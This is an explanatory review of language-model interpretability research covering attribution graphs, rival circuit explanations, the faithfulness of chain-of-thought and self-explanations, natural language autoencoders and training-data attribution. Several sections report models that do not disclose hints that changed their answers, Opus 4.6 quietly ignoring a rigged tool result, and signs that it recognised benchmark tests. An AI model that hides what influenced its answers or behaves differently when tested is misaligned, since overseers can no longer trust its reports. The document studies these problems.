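Long outputs are also hard to trace, because an attribution graph explains one token and a current model may write thousands. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, write that Anthropic's researchers use features to investigate worrying behaviour and can build graphs from them. But even a short transcript can contain thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or exact wording. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn and extracting features from the average. A language model judge preferred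 these features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. These features may help people spot what is unusual about a long response, but averaging discards the order of the steps that produced it.

### The Dallas explanation against the checklist

The Dallas graph explains the output "Austin" without comparing it to an alternative. It can include anything that raised the score of "Austin", even if it raised the score of "Houston" just as much. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote basketball, football and other sports. The features for Michael Jordan promote basketball and count against football, so only they explain why the model answered basketball rather than football.

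In the Dallas example, the interventions provide the alternative answers to compare with "Austin". The "Texas" features explain why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the "say a capital" features explain why it named a capital at all. Both explain the scores Haiku gave to possible outputs, but not the random draw that selected one.

The researchers changed the supposed causes, and the output changed as they expected, although they pushed the features outside their normal range. They also found direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", which may be a second cause. Setting the Texas features to zero, without making them negative, could test whether this shortcut is enough for Haiku to answer "Austin". The experiment on Llama was similar, and "Austin" remained the most likely answer. Something else in that network was enough to keep it first, possibly a shortcut or other neurons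 that also represent Texas.

How well the intermediate steps match the model's own depends on the level of detail. There is good evidence for a step that represents the state, but much weaker evidence for individual arrows, because of the error terms and the fixed attention, and because the transcoder may have merged some steps. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications. The Haiku evidence also covers only the Dallas prompt and a few variations on it.

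People can easily follow the explanation and use it to make predictions. If a model answers such questions in two steps, a graph for another city should contain features for that city's state or country. Patel and colleagues checked 100 such prompts on Gemma-2-2B. Their program found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of them, and a manual check found relevant features in two more. Because Gemma is a different model from Haiku, the result supports the two-step account as a general pattern but not the details of Haiku's graph. The account also suggests that strengthening the features for the state or country should make the right capital more likely. When Patel and colleagues doubled these features' activations, the probability of the correct answer rose, even on prompts that Gemma had answered incorrectly.

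## Whether an output has a single correct explanation

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku support one explanation of the output "Austin", in which the network first identifies Texas, but they don't rule out others that would pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine its value. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the word, and call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard of evidence. Researchers can check every alternative in a very small network, but not in a large model.

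### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on (XOR). The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to identify the network's logical steps and the neurons that carry them out. For example, the network might check whether at least one switch is on but not both. Or it might check for "left but not right" and for "right but not left", and answer yes if either is true.

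They first tested every possible circuit by running it without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of those 85, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations on every input. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

One set of activations can be interpreted in two ways. As a simplified example, suppose that neurons A and B have the activations below, and that later layers produce the output "yes" when the two activations add up to 3.

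| Switches on | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 2 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

A researcher could say that A detects "at least one switch" because it is above 0.5 in those cases, and that B detects "both switches" because it is above 2.5 only in that case. The researcher could equally say that A detects "both switches" and B detects "at least one switch". Under either reading, "at least one but not both" gives the right answer in all four rows.

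Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for neurons where swapping activations had the effects each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

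Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network can contain several copies of an algorithm, as some of the modular addition networks did. Explanations that give the same neuron different meanings are harder to reconcile. The study doesn't show that language models have this problem to the same degree, since their tasks are far richer than XOR. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

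### When an algorithm matches a network

The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, a theory in which a simple algorithm matches a network if corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. For example, an algorithm might look up the state containing a city and then the capital of that state. If a researcher changes its intermediate result for Dallas from "Texas" to "California", it returns "Sacramento". To make the corresponding change in a network, the researcher runs the network on a prompt about Oakland, records the activations that supposedly represent the state, and copies them into the run about Dallas. The algorithm passes if the network now answers "Sacramento". Its score, the interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

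The network may spread the state over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations *h* into a new list in which certain entries stand for the state. They swap only those entries and then reverse the map:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = φ<sup>−1</sup>(φ(*h*<sub>Dallas</sub>), with the state entries taken from φ(*h*<sub>Oakland</sub>))

They usually find φ by training it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, in which each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network, given five assumptions:

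1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from them. It can then calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap and supply activations that make the remaining layers give that answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so the match is not evidence of how the network works.

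Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, and answers with the other name. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm matched models with random weights 100% of the time. Those models can't do the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can.

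Limiting how complicated the map can be makes the test at least partly informative again. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But it was sometimes higher than that accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself. A linear map would also miss anything the network represents in a non-linear way. Researchers can also test the map on names that were not used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps scored low on this test. They conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and that researchers have to judge case by case.

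This objection applies less to the swap that made Haiku answer "Sacramento", because the transcoder was not trained to produce the right capital after a swap. However, the researchers chose which features to change and how strongly.

### Different circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that rival circuits also exist in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After finding one circuit for the Mary and John task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. With the rest of the model switched off, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of those in either circuit.

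Chen and colleagues distinguish this from back-up pathways that take over after an ablation, because they believe both circuits are active in normal use. But a circuit's ability to do the task alone doesn't show that the full network relies on it. The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of goal with a stricter one, which was to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections under the lenient goal and 34% under the strict one.

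Counting shared connections can also make circuits look more different than they are. Across 20 searches, the circuits had 11 connections in common, yet those 11 alone picked the right name over 90% of the time. Three of them were enough for 86.7%. None of the three is essential, because the full model still scored at least 99.8% when the researchers removed any one of them. When they removed any two, it scored about 31%.

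In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They asked five Pythia models to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and varied only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, and those for rare words tended to be larger. But the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Even repeated searches on equally common words produced different circuits.

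To check that their test could detect a difference where one existed, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules. The models had to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer when given another. In six models, ablations had already confirmed that different parts handled the two rules, and the test detected the difference. The main study can't exclude very small differences, or differences between features inside a single component.

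### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption by writing several versions of the same task. For the Mary and John task, they changed the order of the names, added a third person, inserted an extra sentence, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each version and scored it on the others, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated.

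| Model | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Across all four tasks in the study, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. When letters replaced the names in the Mary and John task, neither circuit transferred in any of the three models. In Llama, the circuit for names scored 0.78 on letters, compared with 0.92 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.79 on names, compared with 0.90 for the names' own circuit.

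Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the loss was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts, so some of these "failures" are only moderate losses. They didn't allow for the variation between repeated searches that Makou and colleagues observed. Some one-way failures may therefore be due to a poor circuit rather than a different mechanism. For example, Llama's circuit for sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two people, where the circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three people. The failure between names and letters is harder to explain this way because it appeared in both directions and in every model.

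A high score doesn't prove that a circuit contains only one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A single circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, even though the circuits for the separate tasks were almost useless on each other's prompts. They suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other version's prompts. In the other pairs, the results were not consistently clearer than with random groups.

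Anyone who wants to explain a single answer should therefore check that a circuit for the general task works on that prompt. Attribution graphs avoid this problem because researchers make each one for a single prompt, but a different transcoder could still produce a different graph for the same prompt.

### Choosing between explanations

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of one thing. This fits the results of Makou and colleagues well. Their circuits differ in their connections, but at a higher level they all copy the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared. Pluralism doesn't resolve the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues held the level and the purpose fixed. It also doesn't justify the matches with random networks, because those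 networks don't perform the task at any level.

Simplicity helps more with those matches. Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation by the length of its description plus the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does. If the alignment map counts as part of the explanation, a map that solves the task by itself makes the explanation much longer. They accept that length depends on the reader's goals and background knowledge. Simplicity did not single out one explanation of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

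Prediction on new inputs is a stronger test when they are available. It exposed the maps that failed on unfamiliar names, and it shows how widely a circuit like those of Rai and colleagues applies. It can't settle the XOR case, because the two switches have only four settings and every remaining explanation predicts all four correctly. Language models can be given far more inputs, so rival explanations have many more chances to differ, but some might still make the same predictions on every input. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

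A developer who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. This is a reasonable answer to the XOR result, but not to the transfer failures, because a circuit that stops working when names are replaced with letters is also less useful in practice. Someone who wants to know whether Haiku worked out the state or recalled a memorised answer also needs more than reliable prediction or control. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

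In the meantime, researchers can look for what the successful explanations have in common. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select. Similarly, Anthropic could train several transcoders and check whether every graph for the Dallas prompt contains a step for Texas. If so, the claim that Haiku represents Texas would not depend on one transcoder's features, even if the graphs differed in how they connected that step to others.

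## Explanations in words, from the model or from its activations

People can ask a model how it got its answer instead of tracing its internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues tried both when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Their tracing found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Haiku's answer. But when asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens.

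Haiku described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the network didn't use it. Haiku probably gave that description because the pretraining text contains many explanations of carrying the one and none of the method the network used. Training made both the right total and the usual explanation probable, and nothing in pretraining compares such an explanation with the network's internal steps.

### Three kinds of verbal explanation

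Haiku writes its description in new forward passes, after the answer is part of the text. Attention can still draw on activations from earlier positions, so the model might be able to use some information about how it produced the answer, but it doesn't have to. The description is faithful if the factors in it influenced the answer in the way described.

Many models also write out reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input, so it can affect the answer. It is faithful if the answer depends on the written steps and the steps leave out nothing important.

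A separate model can also read the activations of the model under study and describe them in words. The description is faithful if the activations represent the things described and play the described role in producing the output.

### Hints that models don't mention

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers add something to the prompt that might change the answer. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: B", and look at the cases where the model switches to B. The hint changed the answer in those cases, so faithful reasoning should mention it. In experiments of this kind, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that the reasoning often left out a hint that had changed the answer (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

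Many users read only the final answer, so in *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models to end each answer with a line naming any outside information they had relied on. The questions were mostly trivia and common misconceptions, and the user suggested an answer to each. The researchers also ran each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite the suggestion, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it.

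Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues summarise such results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini scores 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.66, which no other frontier model in the study exceeded.

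The test works by deleting the suggestion, so it can miss one that strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say that "non-influential" means only that removing the suggestion didn't change the answer. The low rates for influential suggestions are harder to explain this way, because in those cases the model rarely gave the same answer without the suggestion.

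### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model's written reasoning can also include steps that had no effect on the answer. Researchers can check by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part they cut or changed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from 2023 that larger models may rely less on their written reasoning than smaller ones, and later evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks. Both findings make sense if models depend on written steps mainly when they can't solve the problem without them.

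Wei and colleagues' own method finds which steps mattered in a particular response. It removes each sentence in turn and scores it by how much less probable every later sentence becomes, including the answer. To test these scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the model's probabilities fell. By this measure, their scores were up to 165% better than scores from prompting a model to judge the steps. Like other deletion methods, the method can miss a step that another sentence repeats.

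*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares the written reasoning with the model's internal steps. For each sentence, the program picks out a few informative tokens and builds a small attribution graph for them. It then checks whether the relations between sentences in these graphs match those in the model's representations of the text, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The program outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. But nobody has a full record of the model's actual reasoning, so the labels in those datasets are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, and a program can do well by detecting the same signs.

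### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Self-explanations can still contain information about how a model behaves, despite the results so far. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests with planted hints become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint gives researchers nothing to measure. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

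For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. An observer, which is another language model, then sees a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts the first model's decision about the second patient, once with the explanation and once without. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

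gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with results averaged over five observers. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

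The explanations might have helped only because any sensible explanation would. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other families also did better with their own explanations, by 1.7 to 3.0 points. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model with access only to the question and the answer.

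Some explanations made prediction worse. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The stated principle didn't explain the choice. Across moral dilemmas, the average gain in prediction was only 6.0%.

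Predicting answers is also a weaker test than matching internal steps. Someone who believed Haiku carries the one would correctly predict its answers to many other sums. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, Haiku's account can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because training never checks their explanations, developers could try checking them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model, then trained a copy of it to predict the results in words, using the actual results as the correct answers. In one set of experiments, they replaced an activation partway through a run and recorded whether and how the output changed. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question.

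The table gives the share of predictions about Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that were right about both whether its output would change and what the output would be.

| Model making the prediction | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half of cases. Training greatly improved the predictions, and it helped Qwen learn about itself more than it helped Llama learn about Qwen.

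Li and colleagues also trained models to describe which inputs activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, compared with 58.5 for a method that reuses the label of the most similar feature in the training set. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, so the advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

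All of these models learned to answer a few narrow questions, and their answers can only be as good as the experiments and labels they learned from. A model that can predict the effect of removing a hint might still generate a false description of how it adds numbers, such as that it carries the one. Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

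Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, targets the line in which the model names what it relied on. They collect a model's own responses, rerun each question without the outside information, and rewrite only that line to match the result. The line names the information if it influenced the response and otherwise reads "none". They then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. The results for Qwen3-8B on users' suggestions were as follows.

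| Version of Qwen3-8B | Influential suggestions not credited | Other suggestions wrongly credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed its answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The version in the third row reached 0.74 when judged on its written reasoning, but surprisingly, the improvement didn't carry over to the final answer, which is what users see. After CREDIT, three other open models scored between 0.85 and 0.90.

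These scores overstate what users gain. Users could score between 0.76 and 0.89 on their own by assuming the suggestion influenced the answer whenever the two agree, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. It is harder to tell which of the agreeing answers depended on the suggestion. On these answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77, while the simple rule can do no better than chance.

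The skill also transferred unevenly. CREDIT's training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from other AI systems. Qwen3-8B improved on some other kinds of information too, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt (from 0.62 to 0.63). When Zhou and colleagues trained it on users' suggestions alone, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. They describe their results as evidence of accurate reporting, not introspection. When the trained model drafted the line in its reasoning, the final version contradicted the draft 26% of the time.

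### Turning activations into text

Self-explanations depend on what a model writes about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), published by Anthropic in May 2026, describes a method that starts from the activations instead. It uses two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation (the list of numbers at one layer and one token) in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

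The researchers train the two copies together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original activation, and the verbalizer earns more reward when this difference is smaller. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

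A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score can be high even if the description is unreadable or false. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style. The descriptions read well because the researchers trained for this style, so their fluency isn't evidence that they are accurate.

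On five tests where the researchers could work out what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative over training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, for example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the reconstruction score, which suggests that the verbalizer wasn't using a private code to convey information.

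Editing a description can also change what the model does. At the line break in the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit, the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor produce one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, Opus ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But replacing the model's activation with the one produced from the edited description didn't change the rhyme. The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

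The descriptions also include made-up details. The one for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Anthropic says in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that its researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

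Used this way, the descriptions can suggest explanations that researchers might not have thought of. For example, they led Anthropic to the training data that made early versions of Opus 4.6 answer some English prompts in other languages. In another case, researchers gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

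### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, which need not include what the activation does.

Suppose an activation is described as responding to apologetic words such as "sorry" and as representing the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, researchers could delete the second claim, or replace it with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the score for reconstructing the activation from the description might hardly change. If the second claim does improve the score, that is because it brings the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the claim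 is true. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how Texas is relevant to a question about Dallas.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing. They also point out that false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims, as expected if the score depends on how close a claim is to the text rather than on whether it is true.

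The distinction matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. Opus 4.6's descriptions suggested that it knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model almost never wrote this. The rate fell or stayed the same when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. But they argue that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way, so the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

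Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses and say the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They still see an advantage over asking the model directly, because the verbalizer is rewarded for conveying the activation fully and so may report honestly even if the model would not. Šekrst and Geld answer that a description can convey an activation fully without explaining the activation's role. They also object that the advice to confirm findings by other methods is hardest to follow for hidden beliefs and deception, where researchers most need the tool.

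Their objection to the training score is convincing, but it doesn't apply in the same way to experiments that change the model's behaviour. In one of these, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random change of the same kind. (The setup is fragile, and the original behaviour didn't recur through Anthropic's public interface.)

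Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which adding the numbers works like giving the model a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. On that reading, the experiment shows that the model responds to the edit, but not that the original state was a belief.

They propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and treating the second part as unconfirmed until an intervention supports it. One option is to edit the claim and steer the model with the difference, as in the reward experiment, although their own weaker reading would apply to that test too. Ablating the state avoids this problem because it adds no new content. If Opus stopped favouring even numbers once researchers removed the state, they would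 at least know that the choice had depended on that state.

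## What it means to attribute an output to training data

Experiments on a network's activations don't show how training led the network to work as it does. To find that out, researchers ask, for example, whether a model would still answer "Charles Darwin" if its developers had trained it without some of the pages about Darwin.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which looks for data that shaped the model's behaviour. A page that names Darwin as the author can support the answer without having made any difference to it, because many other pages say the same thing. A training question about a different book may have contributed to the answer by teaching the model to reply with just a name.

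### Three choices behind an influence score

Researchers call the effect of a training example on a model's behaviour its influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define it as a difference between two models:

influence of an example = behaviour of the altered model − behaviour of the actual model

If training involves chance, they average the difference over that chance. The definition still leaves three things to decide:

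- **Behaviour:** what to measure, such as the probability of "Charles", its lead over "The", or the loss on the whole reply.
- **Intervention:** what to do to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- **Training process:** how to obtain the altered model, such as by retraining from the start or by making one more update to the finished model.

A very small model shows why these choices matter. Suppose a model learns only the average of its training examples, which are 2, 4 and 9. It predicts 5. Without the 2 it would predict 6.5, without the 4 it would predict 5.5, and without the 9 it would predict 3. If the behaviour is the prediction itself, the 2 and the 4 both lower it, the 2 more than the 4.

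Now suppose the correct answer is 5.5 and the behaviour is the squared error, which is 0.25. Removing the 4 reduces the error to 0, but removing the 2 raises it to 1, so by this measure the 4 was harmful and the 2 was helpful. The intervention also matters. Removing the 9 lowers the prediction by 2, but counting it twice raises the prediction by only 1. All of these figures are exact, and they differ only because the example, the behaviour or the intervention differs.

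Li, Zhao and colleagues checked this on a simple classifier for pictures of clothing, for which they could compute influence precisely. They ranked 1,000 training examples by their influence on each query, changed one of the three choices, and ranked them again. They report agreement as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table converts tau to the share of pairs in the same order, which would be 50% for unrelated rankings.

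| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, and the right label's lead over its strongest rival | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss, and the score of the right label | 70% |
| Intervention | Removing an example, and giving it slightly more weight | 99% |
| Intervention | Removing an example, and giving it much more weight | 89% |
| Training process | One extra update, and five extra updates | 98% |
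| Training process | One extra update, and settling at a new optimum after a tiny change in weight | 52% |

The last row matters most for comparing methods. Some popular methods estimate the effect of one extra update and others estimate the effect of training to a new optimum, so their rankings could be almost unrelated even if both were perfectly accurate. The classifier is unusually simple because it has a single best setting of its weights, but the rankings for removing and reweighting an example were also close to unrelated in a small neural network for photographs.

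When attribution methods disagree, researchers often blame inaccurate approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should first check whether the methods are estimating the same thing. If they are, and their rankings still differ, at least one method is inaccurate. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a company in a copyright dispute could report only the method that gives the disputed books a low score.

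### The influence function

Directly measuring the effect of removing each training example takes a new training run per example, which is infeasible for a large language model. The influence function instead estimates the effect from the trained model. The statistician Frank Hampel described it in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017, as *Under the Influence* (2026) recounts.

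The derivation starts from a model whose weights *θ* minimise the average loss *L* over *n* training examples, so the gradient of *L* is zero at *θ*.

1. Give one example, *z*, a small extra weight *ε*, so that training now has to minimise *L* + *ε* × (loss on *z*).
2. At the old weights, the gradient of this new total is *ε* *g*<sub>z</sub>, where *g*<sub>z</sub> is the gradient of the loss on *z*. The weights have to move until the gradient is zero again.
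3. The Hessian, *H*, is a table that shows how the gradient of *L* changes as each weight moves. A small move Δ*θ* changes the gradient by *H*Δ*θ*, so the weights settle where *H*Δ*θ* + *ε* *g*<sub>z</sub> = 0. This gives Δ*θ* = −*ε* *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>z</sub>.
4. The measured behaviour changes by *g*<sub>q</sub> · Δ*θ*, where *g*<sub>q</sub> is the gradient of that behaviour on the query.
5. Each example contributes 1/*n* of the average loss, so removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*n*.

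The result is

change in behaviour after removing *z* ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*<sub>q</sub> · *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>z</sub>

The example's gradient describes how the example pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how easily the weights move in each direction, and the query's gradient measures how much the resulting change in the weights affects the answer.

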